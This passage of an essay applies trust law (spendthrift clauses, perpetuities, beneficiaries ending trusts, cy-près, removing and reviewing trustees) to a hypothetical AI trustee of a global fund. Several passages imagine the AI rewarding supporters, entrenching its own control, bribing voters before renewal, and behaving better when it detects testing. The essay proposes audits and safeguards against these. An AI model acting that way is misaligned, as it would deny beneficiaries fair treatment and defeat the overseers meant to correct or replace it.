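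The settlor's wishes also counted heavily against her. The courts inferred that the directors of the company that settled the trust had wanted the money mainly for the next generation. The minutes did not state this, and all three directors had died before the trial. A developer could steer an AI trustee through similar unrecorded wishes. In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*, an English judgment published by the National Archives, the judge explained that keeping a settlor's wishes confidential can preserve family harmony. That reason is weak for a fund that serves everyone, so the terms should require the trustee to publish any wishes it takes into account.

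### Keeping future payments out of reach

A spendthrift clause stops a beneficiary from selling or pledging future payments and keeps creditors from seizing them. It applies only until the trustee pays the money out. After that, the beneficiary can spend it on anything, and creditors can try to collect it.

American courts often trace their acceptance of these clauses to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nichols, Assignee, v. Eaton et al* (1875). Sarah Eaton's will put her estate in trust and gave her children the income. If a son went bankrupt, his income would go instead to his wife and children, or build up in the fund if he had none. The trustees could still choose to pay him some of it. Her unmarried son Amasa failed in business in 1867, and Charles Nichols, acting for Amasa's creditors, sued for the income. Nichols's lawyers objected that Amasa was one of the three trustees and had received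 $25,000 from the fund since his bankruptcy.

The creditors lost because Amasa no longer had an enforceable right to the income, so there was nothing for them to take. That was enough to decide the case, but Justice Miller also saw no reason to stop a person who gives property away from protecting the recipient from "his own improvidence, or incapacity for self-protection". He thought this did not cheat creditors, because they could read the will in the public records before they lent.

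In *Broadway National Bank v. Adams* (1882), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court turned Miller's remarks into a ruling. A man left $75,000 in trust to pay income to his brother Charles, free from the control of Charles's creditors. Unlike Amasa, Charles kept his right to the income when he fell into debt. The court still refused to let a bank take the income before Charles received it. The man had owned the money outright and could have given Charles nothing, so he could also give him income that Charles couldn't sell in advance.

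#### England's protective trusts

English judges had rejected this in 1811, when Lord Eldon held in *Brandon v Robinson* that someone with an income for life can sell it and their creditors can reach it. English lawyers use a protective trust instead. *Transplantation and Mutation in Anglo-American Trust Law* (Getzler, 2009) explains that the beneficiary's income stops on insolvency, and any later payments are made under a separate discretionary trust. Sarah Eaton's will worked in much the same way. Getzler thinks protective trusts may be uncommon in England today because they are complicated and need active management.

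A protective trust would suit the example fund badly. It would replace a person's guaranteed payment with a discretionary one just when they got into financial trouble, so the AI would have the greatest power over the people who most needed the money.

#### Claims that the clause doesn't block

Most American states let some creditors collect in spite of a spendthrift clause. Section 503 of the Uniform Trust Code, reproduced by CALI, lets the beneficiary's payments go to a child, spouse or former spouse with a court order for support, or to someone who is owed money for protecting the beneficiary's interest in the trust. An influential summary of American trust law, quoted on vLex, adds people who supplied the beneficiary with necessities. FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 760. Trusts and Fiduciaries § 3/503* allows child-support claims against the trust only after ordinary ways of collecting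 have proved insufficient. The Maine Legislature's *§503. Exceptions to spendthrift provision* leaves out the exception for family support.

### Gray's attack

John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, wrote a book against these clauses. In the preface to its 1895 edition, he argued that judges especially should uphold the duty of "paying one's debts". He also accused the U.S. Supreme Court of abandoning its own doctrine. In *Nichols v. Levy* (1867), the Court had called it a settled rule that a beneficiary's interest is liable for the beneficiary's debts.

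Miller's answer about public records works for a bank, which can check them before it lends, but not for someone hit by a beneficiary's car, who never chose to deal with that person. Yet Hirsch (1995), in *Spendthrift Trusts and Public Policy*, found that very few states let accident victims collect from a spendthrift trust. Everybody would know about the example fund, so lenders could leave its payments out of their calculations, but its terms should still allow claims by accident victims and dependent children.

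Gray also objected that spendthrift clauses treat adults as children. He thought they abandoned individual liberty and called paternalism "the fundamental essence alike of spendthrift trusts and of socialism". Hirsch replies that Gray counted only the beneficiary's liberty, since striking down the clause would take away the giver's freedom to decide what to give. Parents usually know their children well and want to help them, and many beneficiaries may welcome the restriction because they know they overspend. Critics had warned that the clauses would make people idle, but Hirsch found little support for this. Few lottery winners in the studies he cites stopped working, though nobody had studied beneficiaries of spendthrift trusts.

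But Hirsch doesn't assume that givers judge well. Parents often still see their children as they were years ago, and they can't correct the mistake after they die. He would therefore let beneficiaries ask a court to lift a restriction that is plainly unsuitable or that unforeseen events have made harmful.

An AI trustee has an advantage here because it could revise its opinion of a person whenever their life changed. But it would not have known each beneficiary for years, as a parent has, and its mistakes could affect far more people. If it had learned to treat an irregular income as a sign of irresponsibility, for example, it could wrongly refuse millions of people.

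### When the money was the beneficiaries' own

The reasoning in both *Nichols* and *Adams* depends on the property being a gift. Miller stressed in *Nichols* that the giver gets nothing in return, and the Massachusetts judges in *Adams* said that whether a man could protect his own property this way was "a different question".

The law firm Young Conaway (2025) quotes the traditional rule from an influential summary of American trust law. If people create spendthrift trusts for themselves, their creditors can still reach their interest in the trust, and so can anyone who buys that interest. If the trust is discretionary, creditors can reach the most that the trustee could pay the person who created it. The pleadings in *Hackley v. Littell* describe Helen Littell putting her property beyond her own control to protect herself from her "incompetency and extravagance". Under the traditional rule,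 even an honest purpose like this would not keep her creditors out.

Some states now allow these self-settled trusts, which Getzler calls a radical innovation. *Trusts and the Rights of Beneficiary Creditors* lists Alaska, Delaware and Nevada among them. It says the trust must generally be discretionary and irrevocable, and its creator must not have defaulted on child support or be trying to defraud creditors.

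The example fund could fall on either side of this line. In June 2026, OpenAI and others proposed that AI companies contribute shares to a fund for the American public, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). If the companies gave the shares freely, they would be givers like Sarah Eaton. But if the fund holds common resources that people already own, as Widerquist argues, there is no giver, and Hirsch's reply to Gray fails because the only liberty at stake is the beneficiary's.

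The rule against self-settled trusts is an imperfect test because it mainly protects creditors and doesn't show that people may never restrain themselves. But unlike Littell, 8 billion people would not each have chosen their own restraint. A legislature could still impose one, as legislatures do with public pensions that workers can't cash in early. It would have to defend the restriction as public policy, since it could not rely on a giver's freedom to attach conditions.

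This argument covers each person's own payments. It gives nobody alive a claim to the capital held for later generations.

### Three requests

#### Selling a lifetime of payments

A company might offer someone $3,000 today for the next fifty years of their $625 annual payments. At a 5% discount rate, those payments are worth about $11,400, and the buyer would earn nearly 21% a year. Many sellers would regret the sale, and a company using persuasive AI could make such offers to billions of people. If a billion accepted, buyers would collect $625 billion a year, an eighth of the money meant for everyone. That is a reason to restrict sales even if every seller understood the deal.

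But a complete ban could hurt people who need cash. Someone who owes a moneylender $3,000 at 40% interest pays $1,200 a year just to keep the debt from growing. Selling the payments would save that person more than it cost. It would be better for the fund to advance the $3,000 itself at 5%. The payments would repay the advance in less than six years, or in about thirteen and a half years if the fund kept only half of each payment. The fund would earn its normal return, except when people died before repaying. The trustee could then refuse to recognise the sale without leaving the person in debt to the moneylender.

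#### Paying for a dangerous climb

Suppose a healthy adult wants to spend several years' payments on climbing a mountain where one climber in fifty dies. A spendthrift clause wouldn't prevent this because, as Hirsch points out, it controls when people can use the money but not what they use it for. The AI could refuse only if it had discretion over the payments.

The AI shouldn't have discretion to refuse a climber's request because the climb is dangerous. It may estimate the danger better than the climber, and it should offer to share its estimate. But the climber has to decide whether the experience is worth the risk, and better forecasting doesn't settle that. If the climber asks for extra money from a pool set aside for urgent needs, however, the AI could refuse because other people need the money more, which is an ordinary decision about how to share it.

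Some requests don't reflect a person's settled wishes. A swindler may be dictating them, or the person may be in a psychiatric crisis. These cases justify a short delay, but a longer one should require a court to find that the person can't make the decision, and the AI's disapproval of the request is not evidence of that.

#### Voting to spend the capital

Suppose 60% of the beneficiaries vote to divide the capital, so that everyone alive gets $12,500. The trustee should refuse, because this would take money held for people who had no part in the vote. It should not refuse on the grounds that the voters would waste the money, since a trustee that could overrule adults for that reason could overrule almost anything they decided. The next section covers trust law's rules on when all the beneficiaries together can end a trust.

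The result changes if the same majority votes to spend one year's $5 trillion return on a worldwide festival. Later generations lose nothing, so the trustee has no reason to stop the supporters from pooling their own $3 trillion, even if it thinks the festival is a terrible idea. It should still pay the other 40% their $625 each, because the majority is free to spend only its own share.

### Choosing the safeguards

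The most important safeguard is an unconditional floor, a payment that everybody receives whatever they do with it. For example, the fund could pay each person $500 a year automatically and put the remaining $125 per person, or $1 trillion a year in total, into a discretionary pool for emergencies such as operations or floods. A floor gives the AI no opportunity to judge how people live, but it ignores differences in need, which is why the pool is worth having.

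A cooling-off period would help people acting under pressure. The terms could delay any advance by thirty days and let the person cancel during that time. The delay would defeat many swindles, but it would do little for someone who makes the same bad decision every month, and it could be disastrous for someone who needs surgery this week. People could choose a longer delay for themselves in advance, as Littell tried to do with her property. That choice should expire after a few years, because people change.

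Limiting the sale or pledging of future payments interferes with people less than controlling their spending. The terms could invalidate any sale of future payments to an outsider, cap advances from the fund at $3,000, and leave people free to spend whatever they receive. Gray would still object that they can't do as they like with their own property. The restriction is easier to defend if accident victims and dependent children can still make claims, and if a person can ask a court to lift it.

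When the AI refuses someone's request for money from the discretionary pool, it should give them its reasons and the facts it relied on, and they should be able to appeal to someone independent. Illinois law, reproduced by PocketLaw, likewise preserves a beneficiary's right to sue a trustee who abuses its discretion or ignores the trust's standard for payments. The number of appeals would make this difficult. If 1% of people applied each year, the AI refused 5% of them, and a tenth of those appealed, there would be 400,000 appeals a year. This is another reason to keep the pool small compared with the automatic payments.

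The floor and the limits on selling should therefore provide most of the protection for beneficiaries, supplemented by short delays when fraud is suspected and appeals for decisions about the pool. The trustee should never be able to suspend the floor to protect a beneficiary from their own choices.

#### When protection has become control

An enforcer should watch how long restrictions last. If the AI kept renewing temporary holds or rarely lifted restrictions, that would suggest it was no longer responding to people's circumstances. New conditions on payments would also be a bad sign if they were unrelated to the reason for the original restriction, such as a fraud check that later requires people to report how they spend their money.

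Few appeals could mean that people are satisfied, or that they fear losing future payments if they complain. The enforcer could interview a random sample of people whom the AI refused, and check whether any had given up a lawful activity to stay in its favour. Testers could also send the AI pairs of identical requests, one from someone who had publicly criticised it and the other from someone who had praised it. If the critics waited longer or received less, the AI would be using its protective powers to reward support.

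## Setting how long the trust lasts and who can change or end it

An AI that used its powers to reward supporters could keep doing so for centuries, because it would never retire or die. Since the seventeenth century, trust law has limited how long a settlor's instructions can bind other people. It also gives beneficiaries and courts several ways to change or end a trust early, but some of the most important ones only work if everyone concerned can eventually reach adulthood and agree.

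### The rule against perpetuities

The rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future an owner can leave ownership unsettled. Under the traditional rule, a gift must "vest", meaning that the recipient's right to it becomes certain, no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect (a "life in being"). A gift that has any possibility of vesting later is void from the start.

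The Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), the official notes to the current English statute, contrasts two gifts in a will. A gift to the first of A's children to reach 21 is valid because A can't have more children after dying, so any child who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of A's death. A gift to the first of A's children to become a doctor is void if none of them is a doctor yet, because a child might not qualify until 30 years after A's death.

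Courts applying the rule against perpetuities considered even absurd possibilities. The Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Rule Against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000), written for the Irish government, mentions the "fertile octogenarian", an eighty-year-old whom judges treated as able to have another child. A sensible family gift could therefore fail because of a child who would never be born.

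Drafters extended the period by naming lives that had nothing to do with the gift, such as all of Queen Victoria's living descendants. A fund for humanity couldn't rely on naming everyone alive on the day it opened, because an English court rejected a clause like that in *Re Moore* (1901) on the grounds that nobody could find out when the last of those people had died. Naming the AI trustee wouldn't help either, because the lives must be human, not those of corporations or animals, according to a standard textbook quoted by the Law Reform Commission.

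#### Reasons for the rule

Judges originally limited how long trusts could last because they wanted to keep land on the market. The Law Reform Commission thought this reason had lost most of its force, because trustees can now usually sell what they hold and reinvest the money. It also doubted that long trusts deprive the economy of capital, since the sums involved must be very small compared with the whole economy. But this second argument doesn't hold for a $100 trillion fund, which would be large compared with the economy.

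The Commission considered the "dead hand" argument the main modern justification for the rule. People who write a trust can't foresee later taxes, illnesses or changes in society, and they can't respond to them after they die. But the Commission found the rule a poor remedy. A court applying it considers only how late a gift might vest, so it may strike down a trust that works well and leave a harmful one in place. The Commission recommended abolishing the rule and letting courts vary trusts instead. Ireland abolished it in 2009.

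### Letting a fund grow untouched

A trust can satisfy the rule and still keep money from living people for a very long time. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797. *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)* (Seymour and Haggerty, 2010) puts his fortune at about £700,000. He left each of his three sons £23,000. The trustees were to invest most of the rest in land and keep reinvesting the income until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild alive at his death had died. The accumulated fortune would then go to his sons' male heirs.

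The family challenged the will in *Thellusson v Woodford* and lost, because the waiting period was measured by lives in being (people alive when the will took effect). At 5% a year, £700,000 grows to about £14 million in just over sixty years. The Ministry of Justice notes that people feared that private fortunes growing this way could threaten the nation's economic independence or even the power of the Crown. In 1800, Parliament responded by limiting how long a trust could accumulate income, for example to 21 years after the settlor's death.

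Thellusson's own fund never became a threat to the Crown. By 1834, when the trustees effectively lost control of its management, they had spent £734,000 on 22,500 acres. That sum was not much more than Thellusson had bequeathed. Lawsuits over who should inherit went on until 1859.

The estate also had a claim on a sugar plantation in Grenada. In 1814, seven years after Britain banned the slave trade, the court supervising the estate asked for evidence of how much to spend on "Negroes and Cattle" for the plantation. The trustees sold it in 1820. People who write a fund's terms today can't know which of their ordinary practices will horrify their descendants, and an AI that followed those terms faithfully would continue those practices.

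#### What 200 years of growth would do

If a trustee set aside $1 trillion of the example fund and reinvested everything at 5% a year for 200 years, it would grow to about $17,300 trillion (1.05²⁰⁰ trillion). If the world economy grew by 2% a year over the same period, the yearly return on that money would be about a seventh of world output. If the trustee did this with the whole $100 trillion, the yearly return would have to be about fourteen times world output, which is impossible. The rate of return would have to fall long before then, but by the time it fell, the trustee might own most of what people can invest in.

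A minimum annual payout prevents most of this accumulation, even in a trust with no end date. A fund that earns 5% a year and pays out 3% grows 52-fold in 200 years, and one that pays out 4% grows about sevenfold. The terms shouldn't let an AI trustee suspend the minimum because it forecasts better results from waiting.

England no longer has a general limit on accumulating trust income. The 2009 Act kept one only for charitable trusts, usually at 21 years. In the United States, Sitkoff (2005) warned in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* that an old rule against accumulations might still apply to trusts that states had freed from the rule against perpetuities.

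### Franklin's two gifts

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young craftsmen at 5% interest. He expected each gift to grow to £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the other £31,000, which would grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century. According to *The Last Page*, he planned for £1,061,000 of that sum to go to the city's people and £3 million to the state government.

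Franklin's forecast of £4,061,000 was about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) reported in April of that year that Boston's fund held about $4.5 million. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* puts Philadelphia's at $2 million, of which the city's share was $520,000. Boston had reached a quarter of the forecast and Philadelphia a ninth, without adjusting for two centuries of inflation.

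This was partly because the system of apprentices and trades Franklin had known died out. Good borrowers found cheaper loans elsewhere. Chris Carosa's *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017) reports that almost nine in ten of Boston's borrowers failed to repay towards the end of the trust's first century, and their guarantors had to pay instead. Boston stopped lending in 1886.

Franklin let later citizens help decide how to spend the money, which kept the gifts useful but also caused disputes. According to Mental Floss, Bostonians argued from 1890 to 1904 about a bath house, a recreation hall and paying off city debt before settling on a trade school. In 1990 Philadelphia first planned to spend its share promoting tourism. After a public outcry, a panel recommended training young people in trades and applied science. Franklin's forecast was badly wrong and his loan scheme lasted less than a century,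 but training for skilled work was still a reasonable use of the money after two hundred years. This suggests that the example fund's terms should state broad aims and let later people choose the methods.

### How long a trust can last now

England's 2009 Act replaced lives in being with a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts. A court can also "wait and see" whether a gift vests in time, so the gift to A's first child to become a doctor now fails only if none of A's children becomes a doctor within 125 years. If the example fund opened in 2027 under this rule, nobody born after 2152 could benefit.

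American states have gone much further. Minnesota has extended its waiting period from 90 years to 500 for trusts created since August 1, 2025. Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* adds that more than 30 other states already allow trusts to last longer than 90 years, and that South Dakota has no limit. The period in Texas is 300 years, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026). A West Virginia bill summarised by BillTrack50 set the period at 1,000 years for trusts created from July 2025. The Cayman Islands have also abolished their rule against perpetuities. Phillips and Grant worry in *Rethinking Gibraltar's trust law and abolishing perpetuities* that Gibraltar will lose business if it keeps its rule.

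Sitkoff says states made these changes to attract trust business and the fees that come with it, so the changes don't show that legislators found an answer to the dead-hand argument. Dukeminier and Krier, in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, identify the main cause as a federal tax on gifts that skip a generation. The tax has an exemption that can shelter a family's money for as long as the trust lasts, so a longer trust saves more tax. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, sees the resulting growth of inherited wealth as a serious and underreported problem.

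A fund for everyone wouldn't concentrate wealth in a few families, but it could still concentrate control in one trustee. A Texas statute, reproduced by Probate Stars, lets a trust last up to 300 years but doesn't let the settlor forbid the sale of land for more than 100. As a similar safeguard, the example fund could continue indefinitely while its specific instructions expired after, say, 30 years unless someone renewed them.

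### When beneficiaries can end a trust

In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will left East India Company stock in trust for a child. The trustees were to reinvest the income until he was 25 and then hand everything over. When he reached 21, the age of majority at the time, he asked for all of it, and the court agreed. Nobody else had a claim to the stock, so the judge saw no reason to make him wait. Otherwise, he could still have sold his right to receive it at 25, but for less than the stock was worth.

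Courts have since applied the same principle to groups. The Alberta Law Reform Institute (2023) quotes a textbook statement of the principle that includes people entitled to the property one after another. The daughter in the family trust and her children could therefore split the $1 million and end the trust, but only if they were all capable adults, all agreed, and nobody else could ever have a claim. Wilde (2023), in *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications*, argues against the usual view that a court has no discretion to refuse such a request.

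American courts give the settlor's plan more weight. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 1889), a father had left his son Adelbert a third of his remaining estate. The trustees were to pay him $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the rest before he turned 25.

As in *Saunders*, nobody else had any interest in the money. The court still refused, because nothing had happened that the father had not anticipated, and Adelbert was less likely to waste the money while the trustees held it. He could sell his interest and his creditors could take it, but the court thought this was no reason to ignore his father's restriction. Many American courts now ask whether a "material purpose" of the settlor remains before they let beneficiaries end a trust.

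#### Beneficiaries who can never all agree

Neither route lets living people close the example fund. About 2.4 billion people are children, hundreds of thousands more are born every day, and most beneficiaries don't exist yet. Every birth also adds a beneficiary, and lawyers already disagree about whether beneficiaries can end a trust if someone has the power to add new ones, as Mishcon de Reya explains.

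Careless drafting could still let adults withdraw most of the capital. Wilde notes that beneficiaries can sometimes use *Saunders* to withdraw a separate share of a trust when that share belongs entirely to them. If the terms gave each living person a $12,500 share of the capital, 5.6 billion adults might together claim $70 trillion. The terms should instead give each person a right to yearly payments and leave the capital undivided.

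*Claflin* would support a trustee that refused to break up the fund, since protecting later generations would clearly be a material purpose. But the same reasoning could preserve a purpose that only the settlor cared about. If a developer's terms listed "advancing the development of AI" as a purpose, courts might still be protecting it long after the developer went out of business. The terms should therefore list the purposes meant to last and state that no others are material.

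### When a court can change the terms

England's Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets a court agree to a change on behalf of children, unborn people and others who can't consent. The court must generally be satisfied that the change benefits them. It usually can't agree on behalf of an adult who refuses, so one person out of 5.6 billion could block a change to the example fund.

The Uniform Trust Code has a more workable rule. A court can change the terms without everyone's consent if something the settlor didn't anticipate has happened and the change would further the trust's purposes. This would cover a war that destroyed the payment system, or a discovery that made the fund's method of valuing assets useless. It wouldn't let a majority take future people's money, since that would defeat the trust's purposes. The rule could be dangerous, though, if an AI trustee described ordinary events as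 unforeseen. Someone other than the trustee should have to prove what has changed, and the representative of future people should be able to oppose any request to change the terms.

A court can redirect a charitable trust's money to a similar purpose if the original one becomes impossible, impracticable or unlawful. This doctrine is called cy-près, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) concerned a Boston man's bequest to build public opposition to slavery. The United States abolished slavery before the courts had settled his estate, so the Massachusetts court approved spending the money on educating formerly enslaved people.

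A court won't normally apply cy-près just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil shares to help needy people in Marin County, a rich area of California. The shares rose in value from about $10 million to more than $300 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer neighbouring counties, but a California court refused in 1986.

The result seems wasteful, and an AI trustee would probably find many similar cases. Suppose the example fund reserves $100 billion for malaria treatment, and the AI calculates that spending the money on clean water would save twice as many lives. Under the ordinary rule, the AI would have to keep funding malaria treatment until the disease was nearly gone. A looser rule would save more lives if the AI were right, but it would also let the AI replace any purpose it rated poorly. The trust's terms could let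 an independent body approve such a transfer for five years at a time. The money would then return to its original use unless the results justified another transfer.

### Removing a trustee that never dies

A human trustee eventually dies or retires, and the successor reads the terms afresh. An institution can go much longer without a fresh reading. The bank in *Nestle* misread its power to buy shares for decades, even though its staff must have changed many times. An AI trustee could repeat a misreading indefinitely, with no new colleague to question it.

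Courts can remove trustees but are reluctant to. In *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), the Privy Council said that the welfare of the beneficiaries should guide the decision, and that hostility between them and the trustee is not enough by itself to justify removal. The Uniform Trust Code's grounds for removal include a serious breach of trust and persistent failure to run the trust effectively. The Code also allows removal after a substantial change of circumstances, if removal best serves the beneficiaries and is consistent with the trust's material purposes, and if a suitable successor is available.

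All these rules require someone to make a case against the trustee. That is reasonable for a human, whose tenure will end anyway, but with an AI it would be safer to reverse the default. Its appointment should expire after ten years unless an independent body renews it, and a major update to the model should count as a new appointment. The fund could still be permanent, since a court can appoint another trustee and so a trust doesn't normally end when its trustee leaves.

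The requirement for a suitable successor could make it impossible in practice to remove a trustee. If only one developer's system could interpret the fund's records, a court might have to choose between keeping a bad trustee and throwing the fund into disorder. To reduce this risk, the trust's terms could require a second developer's system to manage 5% of the fund at all times and to hold a complete copy of the records.

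### Four ways to keep the terms open to change

| Method | What it offers | The failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Bad terms can't last forever | The last beneficiaries take the capital |
| Renewal by each generation | Living people must approve the terms | Renewal becomes a formality, or a chance to raid the fund |
| Amendment by supermajority | People can correct mistakes at any time | A large majority takes from people with no vote, or no proposal ever reaches the threshold |
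| Replaceable trustee | The fund survives a bad trustee | Whoever chooses the trustee controls the fund |

A fixed end date is the simplest protection against the dead hand, and it suits a family trust because a descendant is meant to own the money eventually. But in the example fund, everyone alive on the last day would receive $12,500, equal to twenty years of ordinary payments, and anyone born later would get nothing. People would also have more reason to oppose an extension as the date approached. Passing the capital to a new trust on that date would remove the windfall, but the fund would then in effect continue past its end date.

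English landowning families once used something like renewal by each generation. A "strict settlement" tied up the family's land for roughly one generation. When the eldest son came of age, he could help to release it, but his father often offered him an allowance to tie it up again. Although each heir had a choice, many estates stayed tied up for generations. An AI trustee that controlled people's payments could offer similar inducements, such as unusually large payments in the year before a renewal vote. If refusing to renew meant dividing up the capital, each voter would have an incentive of $12,500 to refuse. A renewal vote should therefore decide only who the trustee is and which instructions it follows, and the capital should remain in trust either way.

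Suppose an amendment needs a two-thirds supermajority, and 60% of the world's 5.6 billion adults vote. If the rule requires two-thirds of all adults, the amendment fails even when every voter favours it. If it requires two-thirds of the votes cast, 40% of adults can change the terms for everyone. Raising the threshold, even to unanimity, doesn't protect future people, because they can't vote. Any amendment that reduces what they receive should therefore also need their representative's consent, and a court should be able to overrule an unreasonable refusal.

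Replacing the trustee changes the least, since the beneficiaries and their shares stay the same. It works well against an incompetent or disloyal AI, but not against bad terms, which the next AI would follow too. It also makes the power to choose the trustee extremely important. A government or protector that could dismiss the trustee at will wouldn't need to take the money, because it could keep replacing the AI until one did what it wanted.

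The example fund could combine parts of all four. The capital would have no end date, detailed instructions would expire after 30 years, and the trustee would serve ten-year terms. One body would nominate the trustee and another would approve it, and dismissing it before its term ended would need a court's agreement. The rules protecting later people's share could change only if the living approved the amendment in two votes ten years apart and the representative agreed. Because this process would be too slow for urgent changes, the court should be able to suspend one of these rules for up to a year in an emergency.

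Drafters can't tell from the text alone whether people will be able to use these powers. They should hand the whole fund to the standby system for a month before the fund opens, and again every few years, and record which payments fail. If officials keep postponing this test because the main system has become too important to interrupt, the trustee is already very hard to replace.

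## Reviewing a trustee that knows more than its judges

Before a court can remove a trustee, reverse a refusal or award damages, it has to decide that the trustee did wrong. Judges often have to make such decisions about people who know far more than they do about investing or medicine. They use process-based review, judging a decision by how the person made it rather than by how it turned out. In *Re Beloved Wilkes's Charity* (1851), an English judge limited the court's supervision to "the honesty, integrity, and fairness with which the deliberation has been conducted". He left the accuracy of the conclusion to the trustees, except in particular cases.

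A judge who can't forecast a currency crisis can still find out whether the trustee read the warnings about one. But such a review only works if the judge can tell what the trustee did and why.

### What a court asks

The UK Supreme Court sorted trustees' errors into categories in *Pitt v Holt* (2013). Those categories, together with the rules on loyalty, give a reviewer four questions to ask about any decision.

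- Did the trustee stay within its powers? If the terms cap the example fund's payout at 4.5% a year and the AI pays 5%, the excess is invalid even if paying it was wise.
- Did it act for a proper purpose? In *Re Pauling*, trustees could release capital for the benefit of young adults, but the money went on their parents' living expenses.
- Did it gather and weigh the relevant matters? In *Klug v Klug*, a mother who was one of the trustees refused to help her daughter because she disapproved of the daughter's husband. The court overrode her because she had never considered whether the payment would be good for her daughter.
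- Was it free of any conflict of interest?

A trustee's poorly considered decision stands unless a court sets it aside, and a court can do so only if the lapse in deliberation was serious enough to breach the trustee's duty. Lord Walker, who gave the judgment in *Pitt v Holt*, said it was not enough that the trustees fell short of the highest possible standards.

The case combined two appeals about bad tax advice. Mark Futter and his solicitor, the trustees of two family trusts, paid out capital after advisers told them that no tax would be due. The advisers had overlooked a change in the law, and Futter faced a large bill. Mrs Pitt, who managed her disabled husband's money, put it into a trust on professional advice and incurred about £100,000 in inheritance tax, which a differently worded trust would have avoided. The court found no breach of duty in either case, because the trustees and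 Mrs Pitt had asked apparently competent advisers the right question and followed the answer. Mrs Pitt could still cancel her trust because she had made a serious mistake, which is a separate ground.

This is a problem for a fund whose legal trustee is an institution but whose decisions come mostly from an AI. The institution could describe the AI as its adviser. If the AI seemed competent but was wrong, the institution might have breached no duty, and the beneficiaries would have to seek compensation from the developer. Lord Walker insisted that advisers advise and trustees decide, so an institution that approved everything automatically would probably be in breach, but one that read the advice and found it convincing might not be.

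Courts have sometimes held trustees responsible for someone else's error. In *Abacus v Barr*, a settlor wanted to move 40% of a fund into trusts for his sons, but his contact at an accounting firm passed this on as 60%. The judge treated the contact as the trustee's agent and found a breach. Lord Walker accepted that small differences in the facts could produce surprisingly different results. The example fund's terms should remove this uncertainty by treating every error the AI makes as the trustee's own.

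Ham, in *The rule in Hastings-Bass after Pitt v Holt and Futter v Futter*, argues that courts shouldn't require a breach of duty before undoing a trustee's decision. Ham had argued this unsuccessfully in *Pitt v Holt*, but Jersey and Bermuda have since passed laws that remove the requirement. Under Jersey's law, a court can undo a decision if the trustee missed something relevant and would otherwise have decided differently, even if nobody was at fault. Lord Walker worried about legal certainty, since people who receive money from a trust need to know whether they can keep it. This is a serious concern when people have already spent a payment, but much less so when the fund can sell an investment. Fault is also unusually hard to prove against an AI. The terms could therefore adopt Jersey's rule for decisions that the trustee can easily reverse, and require a breach of duty before anyone has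 to pay damages.

### When the process was bad but the decision might have been sound

Tobacco lawsuits were depressing the value of RJR Nabisco's food business, so in 1999 the company separated its food and tobacco businesses. Its employees' pension plan held two funds made up entirely of shares in the food business, Nabisco. A group of staff with no authority over the plan discussed the funds for thirty to sixty minutes and decided that they should be sold about six months after the split. Nobody researched the timing. Under the plan's governing document, the funds were to stay, but employees could not put new money into them.

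The two stocks then fell, one by 60% and the other by 28%. The company told employees that the law required the sale, and repeated this after its managers knew it was false. It sold the shares in January 2000. Two months later an investor made a takeover bid, and by the end of the year the stocks had risen by 247% and 82%. Richard Tatum, an employee, sued in 2002.

Under the hindsight rule, a court asks whether the trustee used appropriate methods given what it could have known at the time, so it can't hold the takeover bid against RJR. The rule also works against trustees, because a careless decision is still careless if it happens to make money. RJR failed the test because it had investigated nothing and its managers had worried about being sued instead of thinking about the employees' interests.

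Tatum had now proved a breach and a loss, but the breach also had to have caused the loss. The trial judge required the company to prove that it had not, and ruled that the company had succeeded because a prudent trustee *could* have sold at the same time. On appeal, in *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2014), Judge Motz wrote for the majority that the company had to show that a prudent trustee *would* have sold, meaning that this was more likely than not. Almost anything could have happened, so the weaker test would excuse nearly everyone. Judge Wilkinson disagreed, calling the distinction "semantics at its worst" and objecting to making a company pay for an investment decision that was objectively prudent.

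The choice between "could" and "would" can decide a case. Suppose 100 prudent trustees had studied the Nabisco shares, and 30 would have sold while 70 would have waited. The company wins if the test is whether a prudent trustee could have sold, but loses if the test is whether one would have.

The trial judge reconsidered the evidence and found that a prudent trustee would have sold, since a fund holding one company's shares is risky and both sides' experts thought a sale would take six months to a year. Motz and Wilkinson upheld the finding on the next appeal, *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2017). Diaz, who had agreed with Motz in 2014, dissented, partly because of how the trial judge had treated the plan's instruction to keep the funds. After fifteen years of litigation, the employees recovered nothing. The granddaughter in *Nestle* also proved a bad process and got no remedy,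 but she had carried the burden of proof herself.

English courts have not settled whether to ask if proper deliberation "would" have changed the result or only if it "might" have, and Lord Walker declined to choose. In Ashley Dawson-Damer's case, a trustee had cut her, a widow, out of $402 million without properly considering her needs. The Privy Council treated the breach and its consequences as separate questions and found that she failed even on the easier "might" test. But when a trustee has misappropriated property, courts following the UK Supreme Court's *Mitchell v Al Jaber* (2025) presume a loss, and the trustee must disprove it.

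If the fund keeps a copy of the exact model that made a decision, an enforcer can rerun the decision with the information the AI trustee overlooked, which was impossible with the people at RJR. A hundred reruns would show how often this trustee would have chosen differently. They wouldn't show what a *prudent* trustee would have done, because a flawed model may repeat its error every time, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave unusually well. The enforcer should also give the same facts to systems from other developers.

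### American pension cases in 2025 and 2026

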